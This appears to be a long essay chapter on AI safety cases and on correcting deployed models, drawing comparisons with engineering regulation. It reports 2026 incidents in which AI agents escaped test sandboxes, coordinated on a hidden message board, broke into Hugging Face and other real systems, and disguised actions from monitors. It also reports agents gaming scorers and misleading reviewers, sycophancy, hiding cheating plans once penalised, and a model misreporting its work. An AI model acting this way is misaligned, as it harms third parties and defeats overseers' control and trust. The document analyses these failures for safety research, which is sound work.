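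A policy can also leave out whole settings. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It is unclear whether that includes a research model that OpenAI is testing but never meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real systems during tests of this kind.

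### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024 several researchers proposed that AI developers write safety cases like those for reactors and military aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed proposal, divides a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its example is a model that anyone can use through a free online account, with the objective of keeping the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more below 1 in 10 million a year.

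The example relies on an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into specific dangerous capabilities and tests the model for each one. Relying on capability tests was commonly seen as sufficient at the time. AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, held that arguments based on these tests were enough because existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control.

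Operating experience could never confirm the objective in the example, because by the 3/*n* rule it would take 30 million years without such an event to support a rate below 1 in 10 million a year. The case therefore depends entirely on the tests, the reasoning that connects them to the objective, and the assumptions listed under its scope. One assumption is that a buffer covers the improvement the developer expects from a year of better prompts and supporting software, and from some further training. Once the model's improvement exceeds the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

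Buhl and colleagues say a developer should keep updating its safety case after deployment. If the case claims that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the share it actually refuses in use. The developer should also decide in advance which events require an update, such as a new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that defeats its safety training). But they acknowledge that when and how to make these updates still needs research.

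Pistillo later proposed that companies prepare safety cases at several milestones in a model's development and deployment, and use the results to choose safety measures and revise company policy. This would make new evidence more likely to change that policy, but only if somebody recognised it as evidence against the existing case. In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan still called the debate over these cases "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

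Inability arguments also fail once a model becomes capable of the harm they rule out. Developers test for that capability by giving models dangerous tasks in conditions the developers believe are safe. If the conditions are not safe, the test can cause the harm it was meant to predict.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several models. The models worked as agents, able to run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it switched off safeguards that it applies to the versions customers use. It relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain the agents.

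The agents got out and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

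OpenAI wrongly assumed that its agents were isolated from the internet and from each other. It had recognised unauthorised network activity as a risk and had controls against it, which it says reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". It had not expected separate agents to cooperate, or to find unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software. In the terms used for engineered systems, OpenAI had underestimated a known hazard and failed to check a combination of conditions.

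The extent of the cooperation is clearest in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of this activity came from tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that used a great deal of reasoning effort drove most of the incident. Nobody had checked the combination of an impossible task, a very large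 effort budget and a way to communicate.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Many agents had already worked out the answers by a shortcut, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. METR concluded that the main aim of the attack was to find out how the scorer worked.

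### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others on the shared service during training | No response reported |
| 26 May | Some obtained internet access they were not meant to have | An internal team saw some of this activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator access to the shared service | Responders traced an alert to the test and its message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
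| 4–5 July | Their activity made the service fail | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | They set up a new message board and regained internet access | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 19–20 July | They took over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert started an investigation that led to Hugging Face |

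The isolation had failed by 26 May, 54 days before the alert that exposed the problem. The attack on Hugging Face began eight days before that alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not know of the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

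This closely fits Turner's account of warnings that build up in different parts of an organisation. One team saw the internet access in May, and responders learned of the message board in June. In July, the leaders dealing with the failed service did not understand the significance of the message board. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out the next day. The fixes had closed particular routes, but OpenAI still assumed that its sandboxes isolated the agents. The company has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

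Almost all of this history comes from OpenAI itself. METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked mostly with records from 7 to 13 July. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agreed scope didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were. METR's investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of the missed warnings.

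OpenAI's claims about what would have prevented the attack also need some caution. It says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitors for its review using information from the incident that would not have been available in early July.

OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. The attack might never have started with so few, but single agents made the first useful discoveries.

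### Anthropic's open test environment

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, the day after the review began, the company had identified six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

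The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The instructions were wrong because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about its setup. The connection was open, so Claude did not have to defeat any barrier. Anthropic says that checking the connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

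The environment had something like a manufacturing fault, because somebody had built it in a way that did not meet its specification. The safety argument was flawed because it relied on the specification without requiring anyone to check that the environment met it. A single attempt to reach an outside website from inside the environment could have shown that it did not.

A less obvious assumption was that a model would stop if it came across a real system. The three models involved behaved differently from one another.

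- In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Malicious software that it published ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real.

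Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how far the models act as their developer intends. That description fits the open connection, but it is generous for the runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour. It thinks newer models may respond better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

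Both companies had removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, which left isolation as the main barrier between the models and real systems. Each company says the protections on its released products would have flagged or blocked dangerous actions of this kind. A test without those protections needs another barrier that still works if the isolation fails, such as a monitor that can stop the run.

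### What carries over from engineering

AI systems, like bridges and aircraft, can fail under conditions that nobody listed, some of which appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which OpenAI had given to some of its own staff. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, and reports that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in use. The FAA did much the same with fatigue tests after the Aloha accident. Such tests protect well against known failures but are less useful for predicting new ones.

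The idea of a precursor also applies to AI. OpenAI's agents had left their sandboxes and communicated with one another weeks before they attacked anyone outside, so they had already taken many of the steps that led to the July attack. AI developers have no accident model like the one the NRC uses to rate reactor events, so the on-call staff who let the test continue in June had no figure to compare with a threshold.

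METR wants companies to systematically record incidents like the Hugging Face one and investigate the worst of them, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens more in a report covering all the major AI companies. A shared record would at least show which events tend to come before serious incidents.

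As with reactors, the number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people look. Anthropic knew of no such incidents on 22 July and of three by 24 July, although its models had done nothing new in between. The six runs involved were about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36 per cent chance. A company's lack of reported incidents could therefore mean that its models are safer or that it has not searched.

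### Where the comparison breaks down

These similarities mostly concern how organisations handle evidence. The comparison is weaker for predicting how the system itself will behave, because engineers can use physical theory to work out roughly what happens beyond a tested load. If a brace holds a certain force, they can calculate how near it is to its limit and add a margin. Nobody has an equivalent theory that connects a model's behaviour in a one-hour test to its behaviour over several days. The buffer that Buhl and colleagues describe is similar to a safety margin, but it is based on a forecast of how much more capable the model will become, so it would not cover a model that could already attack real systems and began to do so under new conditions.

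A model's behaviour is also learned from examples and rewards that developers choose. Engineers can compare an aircraft with its drawings, but developers have no specification of what a model should do in every situation. OpenAI found that one agent had received a reward in training after copying an answer it was not supposed to see, which reinforced the behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack. OpenAI believes this communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, and then spread to a setting where OpenAI didn't want it.

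Every copy of a model has the same learned flaw. The A320 computers running L104 also shared a flaw, but a dive by one aircraft did not make the others more likely to dive. On the message board, hundreds of agents could use what one had found. Identical copies still acted differently. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, and some that found the board refused to join the attack. A flaw that every copy shares can therefore appear in only a small proportion of runs. A test of 300 runs without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, which would still allow up to 300 failures among 30,000 agents.

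People also deliberately search for a model's weaknesses. The AASHTO method treats ship collisions with bridges as random, which makes sense because captains don't try to hit the weakest pier. A jailbreak may go from almost unknown to widely used in a day, so its past frequency is a poor guide to the risk.

Unlike a steel structure, an AI system under test can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, the agent had disguised some of its actions, so the transcript misrepresented them. The disguises it saw were small trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its own monitors read, but an accurate log of a disguised action could still mislead a monitor.

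Developers replace AI models within months, whereas a reactor may run for 60 years. Fast replacement limits how long any one flaw stays in use and gives developers less reason to exempt old models from new standards. But each new model starts without a service record and may have the same flaws as its predecessor if the developer trains it in a similar way. The three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents were all tested within a period of about four months. Three months of good behaviour from one of them would have been weak evidence about the next.

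### Whether an AI safety case is false comfort

Critics of safety cases argue that they give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. The Nimrod had a completed safety case when it caught fire. The objection is stronger for AI, where the evidence is weaker and the developer both writes the case and profits from the release. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective. Researchers who work on AI safety cases disagree about how much they will help, according to a survey of their views on LessWrong, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*

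Supporters reply that every developer already relies on a safety argument, and that an unwritten one is harder to check. Developers who write a safety case start by presuming that the system is unsafe, and they have to state their assumptions. If a safeguard later stops working, readers can see which conclusions depended on it. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that an outside organisation write a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe, so that reviewers see both sides.

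The incidents of 2026 give some support to this reply. A safety case for Anthropic's tests would have had to include the claim that Claude could not reach the internet, along with evidence for it. A reviewer who asked for that evidence would have found none. That check would not have required new science or knowledge of how Claude worked.

It is less certain that a written case would have helped OpenAI. By the end of June, some of its staff knew that agents were using a message board and could get around restrictions. A document stating that the agents were isolated would have made the contradiction easier to see. But on-call staff might still have let the test continue, just as the people responsible for the Nimrod rated a listed hazard as tolerable. A case is more useful if it includes a rule for what to do when an assumption fails, such as stopping the test by default unless someone can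 justify continuing it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI has also admitted that its safety rules were outdated and begun to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). New rules can list cooperating agents and unsolvable tasks, but no list will cover everything a general-purpose model might do. Buhl and colleagues think that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible, and that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of for a general release.

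The South Texas engineers handled a similar limit by counting every pipe break that exceeded the load they had tested as a failure. A developer could likewise treat longer runs, larger groups of agents and greater reasoning effort as unsafe until it had tested them. This would reduce revenue, because developers earn more from a model that people can use for anything.

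## Correcting an AI model that is already in use

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, whereas airlines had to send mechanics to each A320. The company can change the model's instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict features or users, return to an earlier version, train the model further or withdraw it. The fastest corrections limit what the model does without changing the model, much like interim measures for aircraft.

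### From new instructions to withdrawal

Most chat products start every conversation with a hidden text, called the system prompt, that sets out how the model should behave. The developer can rewrite it within hours, with almost no disruption to users. However, the model still has the tendency it learned in training, which may reappear in a long conversation. The change also does not affect products that other businesses build on the model with their own prompts. To measure the effect, the developer sends the same requests under the old and new prompts and compares how often the model fails.

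In its rules for outside testers, Anthropic prefers the instruction "You should not access the internet" to the statement "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). That statement was false in Anthropic's own tests, and the company thinks it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

A filter is a separate program, often a small model called a classifier, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Building and tuning one takes longer than editing a prompt. The flaw stays in the model, and people will look for ways to disguise requests to get past the filter. The filter also delays answers and wrongly blocks some requests. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests but also blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful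 ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98 per cent of the blocked requests are harmless. Developers therefore have to measure both error rates, preferably using attacks that the filter's designers have not seen.

Restricting a feature, such as web access, can prevent harm whatever the model tries to do, as long as the restriction holds. Legitimate users also lose the feature, unless the developer keeps it for vetted customers. The best way to test a restriction is to try to get around it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model itself try to escape its sandbox, under close supervision, before they start an evaluation.

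To roll back a model, the developer sends users' requests to an earlier version that it has kept. This works if the latest update introduced the flaw, but users lose the update's improvements, as with the A320s. The developer can compare both versions on the requests that revealed the flaw.

Further training changes the model's parameters, so it can weaken the tendency itself. It takes hours to weeks, plus time for testing, and may make other behavior worse. Its effect is also the hardest to measure, because a model can improve on its training examples without improving on similar ones.

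Withdrawing a model stops all harm from the copies on the developer's servers, but users also lose everything the model did well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Withdrawal also achieves little if users move to another model with the same flaw.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

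OpenAI used two of these corrections in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much too agreeable. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI shapes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

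The company tested the update in several ways before release:

- Standard sets of questions measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it.
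- Experienced staff talked to the model, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

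The A/B test was a poor check on this flaw because people often like being agreed with. It was also hardly an independent check, since user approval had helped to train the update. And an average could hide serious cases. Suppose an update raises approval from 80 to 82 per cent of conversations, but the model encourages something dangerous in 1 conversation in 1,000. Even if all those users disapproved, they could lower the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At one conversation each, that rate would mean 500,000 dangerous conversations a week.

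OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough of the model's behaviour in use to act, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. Airlines could hardly correct a fault across a fleet faster, but this fault reached hundreds of millions of people over a weekend, which few aircraft faults do.

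In its first explanation, published within days, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found that explanation "relatively thin" but compared the fuller account of 2 May to a good report on a computer outage (Willison, 2025). In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a release even when they were hard to quantify and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the views of staff who talk to the model, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. Because it had not announced this update in advance, it said it would announce even subtle ones in future, along with their known limitations.

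Later research supports the decision to trust user approval less. In 2025 Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues had people talk to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Researchers have also identified several kinds of sycophancy. A model may abandon a correct fact when a user disputes it, give way only after several rounds of pressure, or approve of whatever the user has done. Correcting one of these behaviours may not affect the others, and GPT-4o's fault in April was mostly undue approval.

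### Whether training removes a flaw or only its known examples

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that work beyond the examples they were trying to improve. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and hallucination. For each one the procedure was as follows:

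1. The researchers chose a small model, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and three to five public benchmarks for the agents to improve.
2. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a method before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own data.
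3. A separate program scored the trained model, and rejected it if it had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
4. The researchers tested leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and tested one of these methods on a larger model. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model tries to provoke the failure over as many as five turns of conversation.

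The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gained nothing by perfecting one benchmark if it made no progress on another.

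For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on the unseen benchmark. If each comparison were a coin toss, all ten would favour the trained model about once in 1,000 tries. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the Petri results improved for almost every failure and length of conversation. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, the improvement did not generalise. Training on a single kind of example seems to teach the model only about that kind, while training on several kinds can change its behaviour more broadly.

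The agents reduced the flaws but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap by its demanding measure. The researchers also defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, which is narrower than what went wrong with GPT-4o. In a further experiment, they accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. The winning method for sycophancy did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks but worse under Petri, so even several benchmarks together can make a fix look better than it is.

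Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that time cost about $128, excluding the processors used for training, while one researcher cost up to $1,200. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

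Some agents exploited that noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chubu's staff had repeatedly drawn sets of seismic waves for much the same reason. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

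The main study left out some problems that a developer correcting a working product would face. The researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, even though developers regularly update their models, and they measured side effects in only a few areas. In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released version. But Claude Sonnet 5 had been improving the model against the same kind of audit, so the score is weaker evidence of a general correction.

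Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. They are mainly concerned with work that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues accept this limit, and their results apply to flaws that people can already measure. Automated research could therefore help correct known flaws faster, but it would need other evidence to find flaws that nobody has described.

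### Corrections that cause other faults

Training against one failure can make another worse. Chen and colleagues give consistency training as an example, which teaches a model to answer the same way when irrelevant parts of a request change. It can reduce sycophancy, but other researchers found that it can also reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. In the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected any set of training data that significantly worsened one of the ten failures.

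Anthropic had a similar problem with a reward meant to make its Mythos Preview model more honest. According to Anthropic, the model earned the reward by adding excessive disclaimers. It also addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model. Because the model was still in training, the rollback did not directly affect users.

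Penalising a model whenever a monitor detects a fault can also teach the model to hide the fault. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing down its plans to cheat often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. Anthropic added a classifier to its training in the summer of 2026 and modified the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

The alternative is to remove whatever taught the model the behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy an automatic grader. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Flawed training tasks can therefore cause misbehaviour far beyond the tasks themselves, and correcting them may prevent failures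 that no safety test covers. Good behaviour may spread too. According to gentic.news, training on health questions in an OpenAI study also improved results in tests for deception and cheating.

Tests built from past incidents have the same limitation as training on known examples. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as serious as its models showed in the July incidents. It has since added tests of the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

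### The pauses of 2026

After the incidents of that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training and testing until they had better safeguards.

| Work on hold | What happened next | What the company did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its research systems, and extended monitoring |
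| OpenAI's largest planned training run | It was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI announced the delay | Was using smaller runs to check safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, after a model reached the internet in September | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days | Had agents try to escape, fixed the weaknesses they found and blocked internet access |
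| Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests | They had resumed by 31 August | Required stronger isolation, advance checks and live monitoring |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training tasks | Most had resumed by 31 August, after several weeks | Added a classifier; some tasks still needed manual review or an updated classifier |

These pauses limited what newer models could do while the companies worked on containment, but they did not correct models already in use. Most of the published evidence for resuming also concerned containment, and that evidence came largely from the companies.

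The September pause produced the most informative tests. OpenAI's agents found unknown software flaws and wrongly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out harder routes, which a capable agent might also exploit. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew that it affected security, but had not released a new version, so users went without the fix for months.

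METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

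The added safeguards take a lot of computing and staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

In April Anthropic had also stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults such as allowing cheating, and reinstated those only after they had been repaired. This came closer to correcting a cause than the summer's containment work did. But the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from its monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

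### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it used outside tools or services without asking when this could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

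OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat these kinds of behaviour as reasons to block a release. By cancelling the model, it gave up an upgrade that wrote better and could handle complex jobs with less help, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Nobody outside the company depended on the model yet, so cancelling it was less disruptive than withdrawing it later would have been.

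Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying base model, look for the cause of the faults and retrain with rewards for correct behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release shows that OpenAI considered this version good enough. Showing that retraining had removed the flaw, and not just its known examples, would require running both versions on tests that do not resemble the training.

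### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters, or weights, have been published by its developer. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer. The developer can't change these users' prompts, add a filter or switch the model off, and doesn't know how many copies exist. Users also make altered versions and publish them under other names. Roetzer said of the GPT-4o rollback that "if this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back", according to the Marketing AI Institute.

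Safety training offers limited protection once people have a model's weights. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that, in 13 open-weight chat models, refusing harmful requests depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity, and that erasing this pattern stopped most refusals. A developer could publish a version that refuses more reliably, but someone who wanted the harmful answers would keep the old copy or alter the new one.

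The developer can still publish a corrected version and a clear warning, and ask websites and cloud companies that host the old version to replace it. How well this works depends on whom the flaw harms. A business has good reason to replace a model that gives its customers bad advice, but someone using a model to plan an attack has no such reason and would probably keep the old version even if 99 in 100 users switched. Protecting against such attacks requires other measures, such as repairing the software that the model could help attack or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

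Developers have more options before they publish a model. They can train a copy to be as harmful as possible and test it, as OpenAI did before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. They can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained without text relevant to biological weapons resisted long attempts to teach it that material afterwards, though it could still use such information if somebody supplied it in a prompt.

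The case for publishing weights is also strong. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and can keep using the exact version it has tested. ChatGPT users had no such control in April 2025, when OpenAI changed GPT-4o without announcing it in advance. Open weights also give people an alternative to a few large suppliers and let outsiders look for flaws and test corrections. Chen and colleagues used open-weight models for all ten of their main experiments.

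The extra risk from publishing a model's weights depends on what the model can do and whether people could get the same help elsewhere. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks. That judgement concerned the models of the time. Early access to a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. A developer can reduce the risk by running a new model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, because it can still correct every copy if a flaw appears during that time.

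## Who can order a correction to an AI system

OpenAI decided for itself to roll back GPT-4o in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume training. By contrast, a federal regulator can order a company whose software drives cars on American roads to correct that software, and a state can take the company's cars off the road in the meantime.

### How a safety recall applies to software

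The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces American vehicle safety law. In a bulletin on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) counts software and its later updates as motor vehicle equipment, so a company must report a safety defect in its code just as it would a faulty brake.

Equipment has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, where "significant" means only more than trivial. The defect justifies a recall if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. NHTSA judges this risk by estimating future harm. If the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable.

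NHTSA's test for a defect suits design-basis flaws well. The agency can rely on a record of failures without explaining their cause, and if it knows the cause, it can act before anything fails. It can also find a defect in a car that meets every federal standard. The owner of an American reactor that meets its licence is better protected against ordered changes, because the NRC must usually show that a retrofit would substantially improve safety and be worth its cost.

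Under the U.S. Code, the regulator, NHTSA, must hear from the manufacturer and any other interested person before it decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect. If it finds one, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect. Under *49 USC 30120*, the manufacturer must pay for the remedy but can choose between repair, replacement and a refund. Manufacturers usually declare recalls themselves before NHTSA issues an order. A recall may be possible without garage visits, because the company can send out new software.

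### Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported at least eight recalls in less than three years. A recall in February 2024 addressed software that could mispredict the movements of towed vehicles (NHTSA, 2024). Another in June 2024 concerned poles (NHTSA, 2024).

| Reported | Vehicles | What the software did | State of the correction when Waymo reported it |
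|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged how a towed vehicle would move | Finished a month earlier |
| June 2024 | 672 | Could fail to avoid a pole | Finished four days earlier |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Finished over four months earlier |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Finished three weeks earlier |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floods on faster roads | Driving limits in place, final fix in development |
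| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Finished three days earlier |
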